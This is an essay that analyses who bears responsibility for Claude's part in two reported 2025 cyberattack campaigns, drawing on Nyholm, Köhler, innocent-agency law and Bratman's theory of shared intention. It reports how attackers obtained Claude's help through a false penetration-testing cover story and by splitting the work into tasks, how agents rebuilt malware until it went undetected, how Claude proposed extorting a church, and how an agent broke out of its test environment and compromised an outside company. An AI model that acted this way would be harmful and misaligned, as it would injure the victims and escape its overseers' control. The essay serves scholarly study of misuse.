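According to SC Media, security researchers normally look for technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies after a claim of this kind. The later accounts provide little of this. The House committee accepts Anthropic's description in its letter, but the footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article. MITRE also cites Anthropic's report for its list of techniques. Graham's testimony carries more weight than a press release because he gave it under oath, but he was speaking for Anthropic. Guru and colleagues also work at Anthropic.

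Anthropic's September 2026 report supports its account of a Russian espionage group better than the November 2025 report supports its account of GTG-1002. The later report includes a section of indicators, says that its attribution is consistent with public reporting, and refers to a separate Microsoft report on one of the group's methods. The November 2025 report has nothing comparable. The organisations that received the private indicators may be able to check some of Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002, but none of the accounts above comes from one of them.

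Nearly all the facts of the campaign come from Anthropic, so they are best sorted by what the company could see. It had the record of what the operators asked Claude to do and how Claude responded. It can therefore speak with some authority about the targets the operators entered, the cover story, the approvals, the hands-on work inside the networks and the false findings. Its accounts broadly agree on these points, several of which are awkward for the company. The critics mostly dispute how significant these facts are. The rest of the argument can rely on them, provided that Anthropic has described its records honestly.

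The evidence is weaker on what happened outside Claude, including the total human effort, and on points where Anthropic's accounts conflict, especially who divided the attack into tasks. Only the prompts given to the orchestrator would settle that last question, and Anthropic has not published them.

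## The view that Claude was a tool

Anthropic's records show fairly clearly that people started both campaigns and chose what they were for. The case for calling Claude a tool begins there. Its conclusion is that the break-ins and the extortion were the attackers' own acts throughout, just as Peter is the thief when his drone takes Violet's wallet. The argument has five steps:

1. Humans supplied the aim, picked the victims, set up the software for the job, and could approve or stop what it did.
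2. Claude had no stake in the outcome. It received none of the ransom money and had no use for the stolen secrets.
3. Claude has no standing in law, so no court can try or punish it.
4. Claude cannot be morally responsible for anything it does.
5. If a responsible person commits a wrong by means of something that cannot be responsible, the wrong is that person's alone.

The evidence of human control is stronger for the espionage campaign, whose operators named the targets, built the framework and approved the work at fixed points. The extortionist seems to have chosen a type of victim and left some of the selection to Claude. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, he had no fixed approval points but could interrupt Claude. Still, both campaigns existed because people wanted the results.

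Claude could have been a party to the wrong even if it had no stake in the attacks and no legal standing. A man who helps a friend burgle a house is still a burglar if he takes nothing for himself, and a diplomat who shoplifts has still stolen something even if he is immune from prosecution. Having no stake is some evidence that an agent doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose, and having no legal standing means that a court must find someone else to convict.

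Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that Claude cannot be morally responsible. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises why the philosopher John Danaher thinks this of robots. In his view, they can cause an injury but lack the beliefs, desires, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons that would make them fit to blame. The philosopher Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion without denying as much, since he accepts that machines act.

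### Nyholm on supervised machines

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, responds to a worry about "responsibility gaps", which are harms for which nobody seems responsible because a machine acted on its own. He thinks self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a sort, and he distinguishes kinds of agency by what the agent can do:

- *Basic agency* is pursuing a goal in response to one's surroundings, like a simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
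- *Principled agency* is pursuing a goal within rules, as a self-driving car does when it obeys traffic law.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
- *Responsible agency* requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend the conduct or change it.

A self-driving car has supervised agency but not responsible agency, and Nyholm thinks the same is true of a small child.

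Nyholm argues that whether a supervised agent is acting alone depends on who started the activity. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, they are gardening together, even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm also imagines a bank robbery that an adult starts and supervises, while a child with a gun carries out most of it. The adult is responsible, because he initiated and managed the robbery and is the only one of the two capable of responsibility. Nyholm says the same of a driver who supervises a car on autopilot and of officers who give a military robot its goals.

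Nyholm offers questions for identifying which humans are responsible for what a machine does. He wrote them for cars and military robots, but they also suit the two campaigns.

| Nyholm's question | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervised the system? | The criminal, perhaps loosely | The operators, mainly at approval points |
| Who could start or stop it? | The criminal; Anthropic could cut him off | The operators; Anthropic could cut them off |
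| Whose preferences did it follow? | The criminal's, as set out in his instruction file | The operators', through their framework and tasks |
| Who could best observe it? | The criminal, though hardly at Claude's speed | The operators, from its results; Anthropic, from its logs |
| Who broadly understood how it worked? | The criminal, who supplied some of the methods | The operators, who built the framework |

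The attackers are the answer to nearly all the questions. Anthropic is also an answer because it could watch the system and shut it off, rather like the carmaker in another of Nyholm's cases, though how much responsibility a developer has for that is a separate question. Claude is never an answer, but the questions are only about humans, so its absence shows little. Nyholm rules the machine out by claiming that it lacks responsible agency.

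Nyholm denies that a car is responsible for its actions because it cannot discuss the reasons for and against them. This argument is harder to apply to Claude, which can discuss such reasons at length and sometimes refuses requests. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude flagged the political weighting in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, but the user relabelled it in neutral terms and carried on. Claude refused when he wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

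A defender of the tool view can answer that Claude's refusals come from training and are no different in kind from the traffic rules a self-driving car follows. That may be right, but Nyholm defines agency by the functions an agent can perform, so he cannot easily say that a system that criticises and declines requests only imitates agency. To deny that Claude is a responsible agent, the defender needs a further reason, such as Danaher's claim that there are no beliefs or intentions behind the behaviour. The evidence on models' intentions is therefore relevant to the tool view too.

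Nyholm calls these machines collaborators rather than tools, which Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, thinks is too generous. On Bratman's account of shared intention, two agents do something together only if each intends that *they* do it. A passenger may intend to use a self-driving car to get home, while the car's only goal is to reach an address. The journey succeeds, but the two do not share an intention. Köhler argues that putting one party in charge of the other doesn't help, because people in a hierarchy also need a shared intention to act together. He concludes that supervised machines are instruments, as police dogs are. Their users must know the risks, keep reasonable control and not set them on innocent people.

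Köhler's account is the better basis for the tool view, although it uses the word "tool" more broadly than usual. A dog notices things and can be wrong about them, so it makes sense to ask what an instrument of this kind believed, but the answer doesn't affect who is guilty. If a man trains a dog to fetch other people's wallets, he is the thief whatever the dog believes.

The tool view differs from the view that Claude was a deceived agent because it doesn't depend on whether the cover story worked. If the attackers had told Claude the truth and it had carried on regardless, someone who thinks Claude was a tool would say that nothing important had changed, whereas someone who thinks the lie made Claude innocent would have to find another excuse for it. But the tool view does depend on Claude being incapable of responsibility, which Köhler openly assumes about current AI without arguing for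 it.

### What the share of the work shows

Doing most of the work does not make something a principal, so Claude could still have been a tool even if it did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, as estimated. An airliner's autopilot flies most of a long route and is still a tool. A gang leader who plans a robbery and stays at home does none of the work on the day, but he is chiefly responsible for it morally, even if English law might class him as an accessory.

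The share of the work that people do also changes for reasons unrelated to guilt. A safe-cracker who replaces his hand drill with a power drill does much less of the work but is no less guilty. If the espionage group had skipped half its reviews, the human share would have fallen, but nobody would think the operators were less responsible.

However, these examples aren't enough to show that Claude was a tool. The gang leader's guilt doesn't excuse the men he sent. On Lepora and Goodin's account, each co-principal is responsible for the whole wrong, so the attackers' responsibility wouldn't reduce any responsibility Claude had.

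Nyholm's robbery shows the same thing if we replace the child with a second adult. One adult still starts and supervises the robbery and the other still does most of the work, but now both are guilty. The child was therefore innocent because she was a child, not because of the supervision or the division of labour. Likewise, an autopilot is not a party to the journey, whether it flies 10 per cent of the route or 90 per cent.

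Claude's share of the work is still useful evidence on two narrower questions: how much Claude contributed, and how closely the humans can have supervised the work. The size of Claude's contribution counts towards blame in Lepora and Goodin's formula, but only if Claude was responsible to begin with.

Which decisions Claude made matters more than how many it made. A single instruction at the start of an intrusion may settle who gets hurt, even if nine-tenths of the keystrokes involve no such decision. Anthropic similarly distinguishes autonomy from harm in discussing the campaigns of 2026. Several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations in which a human directed every step.

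### Are agentic attack systems still tools?

The main objection to the tool view is that agentic systems are too unlike ordinary tools for the comparison to hold. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, give the fullest version of it. An ordinary hacking tool can do a limited list of things, its user points it at a particular target, and using it well takes skill. Happe and colleagues argue that agentic systems are indeterminate in three respects:

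- **Decisions.** The same system may act differently on two runs, and the model may invent a justification for what it did afterwards. Someone can also swap in a more capable model after the tool's release.
- **Impact.** The author of an ordinary exploit writes code to attack one known weakness. An agent gets an abstract goal and a broad set of tools, so building one is more like teaching students how to hack. A malicious website can even contain text that redirects the agent to attack somebody else.
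- **Users.** People with little training can now carry out attacks that used to take years of it.

Some older tools were indeterminate in one of these ways. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, let more people hack, but its set of attacks was fixed and a human still chose the target. A network scanner can have unpredictable effects on the equipment in a power plant, but few people can get near enough to run one there. According to Happe and colleagues, such limits can make up for one kind of indeterminacy but not for all three at once.

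This is a good reason to regulate agentic systems differently, but only part of it counts against the tool view. Who can use a thing doesn't affect whether the thing is a party to what they do with it, so a gun is still a tool even if anyone can fire it.

An instrument with unpredictable effects is more dangerous, which tends to increase its user's responsibility. Nyholm gives the example of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable is responsible for the harm it does. Köhler says it is simply reckless to send an armed robot into combat when nobody can predict how it will carry out its task.

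The unpredictability of Claude's decisions is a more serious problem, because it may come from something closer to judgement than to chance. When Claude sorted stolen files by intelligence value, the result depended on what was in them. Nyholm accepts that unpredictability could threaten human responsibility if it came from significant autonomy in the machine. Sensible choices that the operators had not specified are some evidence of such autonomy, though variation between runs does not show it.

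Happe and colleagues report a reply to their own objection, and they take this reply from the law on principals (those who give instructions) and agents. It holds that someone who delegates a task to an autonomous system remains responsible for its foreseeable actions and can never pass that responsibility entirely to the makers of the model or the tool. Happe and colleagues assume that nobody built the model for malicious purposes or hid malicious instructions in the tool.

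The paper also excludes malicious hackers from this part of its analysis, because they do not follow the ethical codes it is about. Applying the reply to the attackers of 2025 therefore goes further than the paper does, but the attackers are an easier case than the ones it covers. A legitimate security tester may have to answer for damage that he should have foreseen, and the attackers actually intended the break-ins.

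The paper also helps to explain the purpose of the approval points. Human approval lets well-meaning operators prevent accidents. As Happe and colleagues point out, it doesn't prevent deliberate harm, because a malicious operator can just approve the attack. An operator in the espionage campaign who reviewed Claude's findings and approved a break-in was ordering it. This is strong evidence that the operators were responsible for the attacks, but it doesn't settle whether they alone were responsible.

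### How far supervision can recede

"Tool" is a natural description of Claude's role in most of its recorded misuse. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 per cent had used AI to develop attack capabilities (mostly malware) and about 65 per cent to disguise files or code, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move around inside a victim's network. Most use was therefore preparatory, with the model helping to write something and a human deciding whether to run it.

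However, about 56 per cent of the accounts had used AI to collect data from compromised machines, which is not preparation in the ordinary sense. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for misuse in general. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher also rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year studied to 56 per cent in the second, partly because more people were asking for help inside live networks. Better detection may also have contributed.

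Most criminals' use of Claude is a poor guide to the two campaigns of 2025, because in both of them Claude worked inside the victims' networks. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, are closer comparisons. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic writes that humans "have retained the decisions that matter most to them", including whom to attack and how to make money from the results.

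These cases show how little supervision is possible, but they don't establish what is usual. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats Anthropic's warning that they are not typical misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* for The Record, adds that the company gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

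The Russian espionage group in the report, GTG-20006, had agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Although the agents did this without being asked each time, they were following a standing instruction, since Anthropic says that they "were designed to" keep doing it. In another passage, which Martin quotes, Anthropic says that "the actor used Claude to" find, change and redeploy the detected parts. The two descriptions are compatible, because a tool can act without being asked each time if somebody has set it to do so, as a thermostat does.

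Other groups supervised their agents even less:

- Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says that operators in such attacks often may not understand a victim's systems and leave the details to the AI.
- A Chinese-speaking group ran 13 agents on a schedule, with no human in the loop, to collect material from websites. Its search for software flaws also continued while its members were away.
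- A financially motivated Russian speaker had agents test and exploit live websites without supervision. His operation attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

Happe and colleagues also describe JadePuffer, a ransomware operation from July 2026, as the first documented case of a language model performing the whole operation.

The tool view can survive even if people no longer approve the machine's actions, understand them in detail or have the power to intervene. A poacher who sets a snare and goes home is not supervising it, cannot stop it from closing and doesn't know which animal it will catch, but he is still the one who catches the animal. Once people cannot intervene, the tool view can no longer rely on Nyholm, who limits his account to machines that people can control or at least stop. It then depends on the human's decision to start the machine, which is enough for Köhler.

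The tool view is harder to defend when an agent commits a wrong that nobody directed it to commit. Happe and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment during a hacking exercise and compromised an outside company's systems, which they call "cheating". The people running the exercise wanted to see what the agent could do within it. They may have been careless, but they did not plan the intrusion, so it was not their act in the way that a burglary is a burglar's. Carelessness is easier to prove in later cases, because anyone who gives a capable agent a hacking task after such an incident has less excuse for being surprised.

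The tool view therefore reaches its limit when the model's output, rather than any human's instruction, determines that someone will be wronged or who it will be, in a way the humans neither asked for nor should have expected. Even then, the model is not automatically a wrongdoer. If it cannot be responsible, the result may be one of the responsibility gaps that Nyholm set out to avoid or, if everyone took proper care, what Köhler would call an accident.

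Both campaigns of 2025 fall well short of this limit, because the attackers wanted the intrusions, the data and the ransoms. The extortion of the church comes closest, because Claude proposed threatening to expose the donors, and the criminal may not have thought of that himself. But he had stolen the church's data and asked how to extort money with it, and a threat to publish the most embarrassing part was a predictable answer.

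## The view that Claude was a deceived agent

Like defenders of the tool view, people who see Claude as a deceived agent blame the attackers, but they do so because the attackers lied to Claude. They think Claude broke into the networks because it believed a false story, and that whoever tells such a story is responsible for what follows.

### The rule of innocent agency

Suppose a man causes someone else to do a criminal act, and she either doesn't know what she is doing or is incapable of guilt. If he has the state of mind that the crime requires, criminal law treats him as the principal in that crime.

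*The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) recounts a classic English example, *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead had boarded it with a nurse. She gave the nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and claimed it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away. Later, the nurse's young son gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, even though the nurse she had deceived never gave the drug and she had never asked the boy to give it.

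American law has the same rule in two forms. The Model Penal Code is the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes. Under section 2.06(2)(a), a person is accountable for someone else's conduct if he has the culpability that the offence requires and causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in that conduct. "Irresponsible" covers people who could not be guilty whatever they knew. A textbook excerpt on vLex stresses that the person held accountable must *cause* the conduct, and that helping with it is not enough.

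The federal version is section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code (*Principals*, 2011). It punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person did it directly. According to the revision notes, this covers someone who avoids doing the act himself but has "an innocent agent or instrumentality" commit an indispensable part of the offence. A prosecutor who relied on that wording would not have to decide whether Claude was an agent or an instrument.

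*R v Butt* (1884), another of Alldridge's cases, is closer to the hacking campaigns than *Michael* is. A man gave his employer's bookkeeper false information, intending it to go into the books. The bookkeeper entered it in good faith, and the court convicted the man as principal of falsifying accounts. The bookkeeper had done ordinary professional work relying on a lie, which is roughly how Anthropic describes Claude's part in the espionage campaign.

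Alldridge thinks the law could do without the rule. For crimes defined by a result, such as a death, he would say that the mother killed her baby by handing over the laudanum and that the boy was only the means. For crimes defined by a particular act, such as theft, he objects that applying the rule means pretending the deceiver did something he didn't do. He would instead convict the deceiver as an accessory, because the act was still wrongful and the agent's excuse covers only her. The attackers' offence would then have a different name, but they would still be guilty, because an excuse for Claude would not make the break-ins any less wrong.

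One of Alldridge's puzzles involves using a robot to commit burglary. Burglary requires the burglar to enter a building, and it is doubtful whether someone who sends in a child, a trained monkey or a machine has entered it. Hacking hardly raises this problem, because everyone who breaks into a computer over a network uses software to do it.

### The rule applied to the espionage campaign

Under the Model Penal Code's version of the rule, a prosecutor would have to show that the espionage operators had the state of mind the crime requires, that they caused Claude to commit it, and that Claude was innocent or irresponsible.

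The operators' state of mind is easy to establish. They chose the targets, knew that they had no permission and wanted what was inside. They may not have been thinking about a particular database when Claude opened it, but this probably doesn't matter. Alldridge raises the same difficulty about Fagin, the gang leader in *Oliver Twist*, who might be asleep while one of his boys steals a handkerchief. On Alldridge's reading, the test under the Model Penal Code is what the person intended when he sent the agent out. The operators knew what kind of work they were sending Claude to do, and they renewed their decision at each approval point.

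Showing that the operators caused the break-ins takes more argument, because Claude worked out how to get in. Alldridge reports the legal scholar Sanford Kadish's view that a voluntary human act breaks the chain of causation if the person acts autonomously and knows all the relevant facts. Even if we treat Claude as a person for this purpose, its choices would not break the chain unless it knew that the targets hadn't agreed to a test. If it believed the cover story, it unknowingly used its ingenuity to further the operators' crime. If it didn't believe the story, the operators are still guilty, but they instigated or joined in a crime rather than using an innocent agent.

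Claude's innocence depends on permission, which separates a penetration test from a crime. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer *without authorisation*. The operators claimed to work for security firms, implying the permission that would have made the intrusions lawful. A mistake of fact is a defence under the provisions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest belief that the client had agreed would therefore defeat a charge that required knowledge, though perhaps not one that required only negligence.

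The cover story explained the early phases better than the later ones. An honest tester scans the client's systems, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Anthropic reports that the framework connected Claude to dedicated penetration testing machines and security assessment tools, which also fit the story. A tester might also try stolen passwords to see how far an intruder could get, but would have less obvious reason to sort a company's secrets by their intelligence value. Whether Claude should have noticed is a separate question, but the legal rule applies to each act separately, so an agent can be innocent of the break-in but not of the theft.

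Some sub-agents may have received a bare task without the cover story, in which case nobody lied to them directly. The mother in *Michael* hadn't told her story to the nurse's son either, as far as Alldridge's account goes, and she was still guilty. A sub-agent that tests a stolen password is innocent if it doesn't know that the password is stolen or that the owner objects, whether it was lied to or just not told.

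On this view, Claude is in much the same position as the locksmith in version A, who opens a safe for a man who falsely claims to own it. Both choose the method and do the central act themselves, and both would be doing honest work if the story were true. But the locksmith can check more. He can look at the name on the office door, ask for identification and watch the man's face while he answers. Claude had only the operators' word and what it found inside the networks. Having so little to check is a reason to forgive Claude for believing the operators, but it is also a reason for caution, because a locksmith who never met his clients would be unwise to open safes based only on a letter.

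### Hallevy and Krook on AI as an innocent agent

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, applied the rule to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Under one of his three models of liability, "perpetration via another", the AI is an innocent agent, comparable to a child or a mentally incompetent person, and the guilty party is the programmer or user who exploits it. In one of his examples, a programmer designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night. In another, the owner of a servant robot orders it to assault any intruder. In both cases the human is liable for the offence and the robot is not.

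The espionage operators fit this model as users, but Hallevy's robots aren't deceived. The programmer, for example, doesn't falsely tell the factory robot that the building is due for demolition. The robot is innocent because it lacks the capacity for guilt, so under this model the operators would be guilty even if they had told Claude the truth. The model therefore fits the tool view better than the view that deception excuses Claude.

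Hallevy doesn't think the model suits an AI that commits an offence based on its own accumulated experience, or one that is only partly innocent. His other two models cover such cases. Under one, programmers and users are liable for offences that were a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. Under the other, the AI itself is liable if it meets the ordinary requirements of an offence. Claude's use of its own knowledge to find a way into each network doesn't necessarily take it outside the first model, because the operators had asked it to break in and Claude chose only the method.

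The legal scholar Joshua Krook reaches a similar result in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. He mostly discusses innocent agency in relation to people an AI hires to run errands, such as buying a backpack for a terrorist attack they know nothing about. He then suggests that AI agents with criminal instructions "might be immune from prosecution for the same reasons", assuming that courts can one day prosecute them.

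The reasons he gives for a hired person's innocence include ignorance of the crime, a mistaken belief and being under age. He doesn't specify which of these would protect the AI, which depends on what its user has told it. If the user openly orders a crime, the AI is not ignorant of it and could be innocent only because it lacks capacity, as a child does. Krook thinks current law would reach this result anyway, because an artificial entity has no mind in the legal sense. If the user has lied to the AI, it could be innocent either because it was deceived or because it lacks capacity.

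Krook's hired helpers also have a better excuse than Claude's sub-agents, because buying a backpack is legal, while trying a password on somebody's server is generally legal only if the owner agrees. Dividing up the attack could hide the plan from a sub-agent, but the sub-agent still had to believe or assume that somebody had given permission.

Krook treats the espionage campaign as an example of a criminal user, whose liability he finds straightforward. The user intended the crime, and even if he only ordered it, he would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy. Krook is less sure about an AI that goes further than its user intended. He thinks the user is responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. He cites *Chan Wing-siu* for this test, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *Jogee* and treated foresight only as evidence of intention. The operators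 intended the break-ins and thefts, so they would be guilty under either test. The choice of test might matter for the hidden account that Claude created in one victim's database, if nobody had asked for it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, after both campaigns, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic says that if someone gives Claude false context to get its help, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to that person. The company adds that Claude behaves reasonably if it does its best on a sensible interpretation of the information it has, even if that information later proves false.

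This is weaker than the legal rule. An innocent agent in law has no guilt for the offence, whereas "at least part" leaves room for a deceived model to keep some responsibility. The requirement of a sensible interpretation also limits who can benefit. It would protect a locksmith who believed a plausible client, but not one who believed a client unable to say what was in his own safe.

A second passage in the constitution is less favourable to Claude. Anthropic wants it to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through the free actions of a third party. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to someone who then broke in. Claude resembles the first locksmith because it carried out most of the break-ins itself. The passage also counts partly in Claude's favour, because Claude was acting on instructions and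 Anthropic asks for an even higher standard when nobody has requested the behaviour.

The two passages are compatible, because a lie can reduce an agent's blame afterwards even if the agent should have been more careful beforehand. Together they suggest that a model should have better evidence of permission before it breaks into a network than before it explains how such a break-in works. But they aren't independent evidence about the 2025 attacks. Anthropic wrote the constitution to guide Claude's conduct, and the company has an interest in a principle that moves responsibility from its product to the people who misuse it.

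### Deception and the capacity for guilt

Defenders of the tool view can object that excusing Claude already treats it as an agent, since nobody excuses a key for opening the wrong door. If Claude is innocent because it was lied to, then it had beliefs, acted on them and would have been to blame if it had known the truth, which the tool view denies.

One reply is that the legal rule has never required its agents to be capable of guilt. Children under ten cannot commit crimes in English law, and on the accepted view an adult who gets a nine-year-old to take someone's handkerchief for him commits theft as the principal. Lawyers have traditionally counted animals as innocent agents too. The Law Commission of England and Wales left animals out of its draft criminal code in 1989, and Alldridge objected that the case for including them was in some ways stronger than the case for including people,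 if the rule grew out of crimes committed with instruments. A court could treat AI models as innocent agents without deciding whether they are capable of guilt.

That reply is enough to show that the attackers are guilty, but it doesn't show that the deception excuses Claude. Fagin is guilty even if his boys know they are stealing, so he doesn't need to lie to them. If Claude is innocent for the same reason as a nine-year-old pickpocket, the cover story is irrelevant, and the deceived-agent view gives the same verdict as the tool view on the same grounds.

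A more promising view is that an agent can be innocent for two reasons at once. Suppose a man tells a six-year-old girl that a purse on a park bench is his and asks her to fetch it. She is too young to be guilty of theft, but he has also deceived her, and if she would have refused to steal, the lie explains why she went. To be deceived in this sense, she only has to take in what he tells her and act on it. Claude seems to do both. Anthropic says that the operators "had to convince" it, and in another case a user got Claude to continue by describing the same scheme in neutral terms. The lie therefore probably affected what Claude did.

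This still doesn't make the lie an excuse, because the girl's age would have excused her without it, and Claude would also be excused without it if it lacks the capacity for guilt. The deceived-agent view is therefore best put as the claim that if Claude can be blamed for anything, its false belief is a reason not to blame it for the break-ins. Someone who thinks that Claude cannot be blamed for anything can accept this and still call it a tool. The claim matters more to people who are unsure, because they can use it to work out what would follow if models turned out to be capable of guilt.

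### When deception excuses only in part

Sometimes the deceived person is guilty as well. The best-known example is the Cat King case, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1988. A woman and a man had persuaded a suggestible police officer that an evil being called the Cat King threatened the world. The woman was jealous of her former boyfriend's wife, so she and the man told the officer that the Cat King would kill millions of people unless the wife was sacrificed to him. Despite his scruples, the officer stabbed the wife in her flower shop, but she survived.

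The court held that the officer was guilty of attempted murder. He believed he was allowed to kill her, but he could have avoided this mistake, so it reduced his guilt without removing it. The court also held that the people who deceived him were guilty as perpetrators, not just as instigators, because they had created his delusion and used it to direct him. German lawyers call someone in their position a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

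English lawyers have a related idea, the *semi-innocent agent*. Alldridge quotes an example from the Law Commission's draft code in which one man encourages another to trip up a third. The first man knows the victim's bones break easily and wants his leg to break, while the second expects only cuts and bruises. When the leg breaks, the first man is guilty of intentionally causing serious harm and the second of recklessly causing harm.

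A critic of the deceived-agent view can therefore accept that the attackers lied to Claude and were fully guilty, and still hold Claude partly to blame.

The Cat King case supports this view less than it seems to, because the officer would have acted unlawfully even if the story had been true. German law does not let someone kill one person to save a larger number. But if the targets really had hired the operators to test their defences, breaking in would have been legitimate. The Model Penal Code similarly holds a person liable for a lesser offence if the conduct would have been that offence "had the situation been as he supposed". An authorised security test is not an offence, so if Claude believed the story, this provision would leave nothing to charge it with for the break-ins.

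The ransom work in the extortion campaign is harder to excuse as the result of deception, because permission to test a network does not cover blackmailing its owner. A security test could conceivably include a mock ransom note, but in Anthropic's account the criminal simply asked for a way to extort the church.

Claude could also have been careless in believing the story. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is negligent if she failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. She is reckless if she consciously disregarded such a risk. If she was aware of a high probability that something was true, the Code treats her as having known it, unless she believed it was false. Krook similarly thinks that a hired helper who suspects a crime and prefers not to ask questions may have a guilty mind. How much of this could apply to Claude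 depends on what the instance that acted had in its context and how it interpreted the warning signs.

If Claude was careless, the German case suggests that it would bear some blame for the break-ins without being the attackers' co-principal. Lepora and Goodin's scheme leaves its relation to the attackers open. The police officer and the people who deceived him were all perpetrators, but they had no shared plan, because the woman wanted a rival dead and he wanted to save the world. A careless Claude would have had even more excuse than he did, since the story it was told, if true, would have made the break-ins lawful.

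## The view that Claude was a co-principal

People who call Claude a co-principal claim that it shared a plan with the attacker in at least one campaign. An agent who carelessly believes a false story does not share a plan with the person who told it. The extortion campaign is their better case, because the criminal asked Claude outright for a way to extort a church.

Suppose the operator had hired a human hacker instead. She breaks into the networks, decides which files to take, works out what each victim can afford and writes the threats. When he asks how to get money out of the church, she suggests exposing its donors. If she knew what they were doing, nobody would say she had merely helped him with his crime. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it writes that, with AI assistance, "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team", and the members of such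 a team would be co-principals.

The argument has five premises:

1. Claude itself broke into the networks and copied the data. *(Fact, on Anthropic's account.)*
2. Claude chose what to copy, worked out the ransoms and proposed ways to profit from the data. *(Fact, on Anthropic's account, although the criminal may have had the final say.)*
3. Someone who does these things under a plan she shares with another person is a co-author of the wrong. *(Widely accepted for human beings.)*
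4. Claude and the criminal shared a plan to extort the victims. *(Contested.)*
5. Claude is capable of being the author of a wrong. *(Contested.)*

If all five are true, Claude was a co-principal in the extortion. Someone who thinks Claude was a tool will deny that it can be the author of anything, and someone who thinks the cover story deceived it will deny that there was a shared plan.

Hardly anyone disputes what Claude did, but a deceived person could have done all of it. The argument that Claude was a co-principal therefore depends on whether it shared a plan with the attackers, at least for people who accept that Claude could be guilty of something.

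### Bratman's conditions for a shared intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe performing there could make exactly the same movements, but Searle thinks only the dancers would be acting together, because of what they intend. If he is right, even a complete log of who did what would not be enough to show that Claude and the criminal acted together.

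Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of the ordinary plans of the people involved. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of two people who travel to Boston. They share an intention to do so if:

1. each intends that the two of them travel to Boston;
2. each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention to go, which Bratman calls *interlocking*;
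3. each intends their more detailed plans to *mesh*, or fit together, and intends that they respond to each other along the way;
4. each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal;
5. all this is more or less out in the open between them.

The travellers can have different reasons for going. The joint act can also be wicked, since Bratman's examples include people who torture someone together.

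Bratman offers these conditions as *sufficient* for a shared intention, and leaves open whether people can share one in other ways. If a case fails the test, a defender of the co-principal view needs other grounds for saying that the intention was shared. The theory is also about equals. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) applies it to two people singing a duet but not to an orchestra with a conductor, because the conductor has authority over the players. Claude took instructions from the attackers, so it was more like a player in the orchestra.

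The table shows how the conditions apply to both campaigns, with meshing and responsiveness in separate rows. The joint act is the wrong itself, which is extortion in one campaign and the theft of secrets in the other. For the sake of argument, Claude is assumed to be able to have intentions.

| Condition | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Both intend the joint act | **Unclear.** The criminal did. Claude proposed ways to extort money, but may only have been answering a request. | **Unclear.** The operators did. What Claude intended depends on whether it believed the cover story. |
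| The intentions interlock | **Unclear.** The criminal lied about the break-ins but asked openly for an extortion scheme. | **Not met.** The operators relied on Claude's willingness to run a test, not on any willingness to steal. |
| The detailed plans mesh | **Met.** Claude worked from the criminal's guide, and its ransom figures served his aim. | **Met.** Claude's methods served the operators' choice of targets. |
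| Each responds to the other | **Met.** The criminal nudged Claude, which supplied new methods when earlier ones failed. | **Met.** Claude reported its findings, and the operators approved or questioned them. |
| Each intention depends on the other | **Unclear.** Claude worked only while he used it, but he might have carried on without it. | **Unclear.** The operators built their framework around Claude, but might have switched to another model. |
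| All this is in the open | **Unclear.** He asked for the scheme openly, but his instruction file still described the work as testing. | **Not met.** The operators hid their purpose from Claude. |

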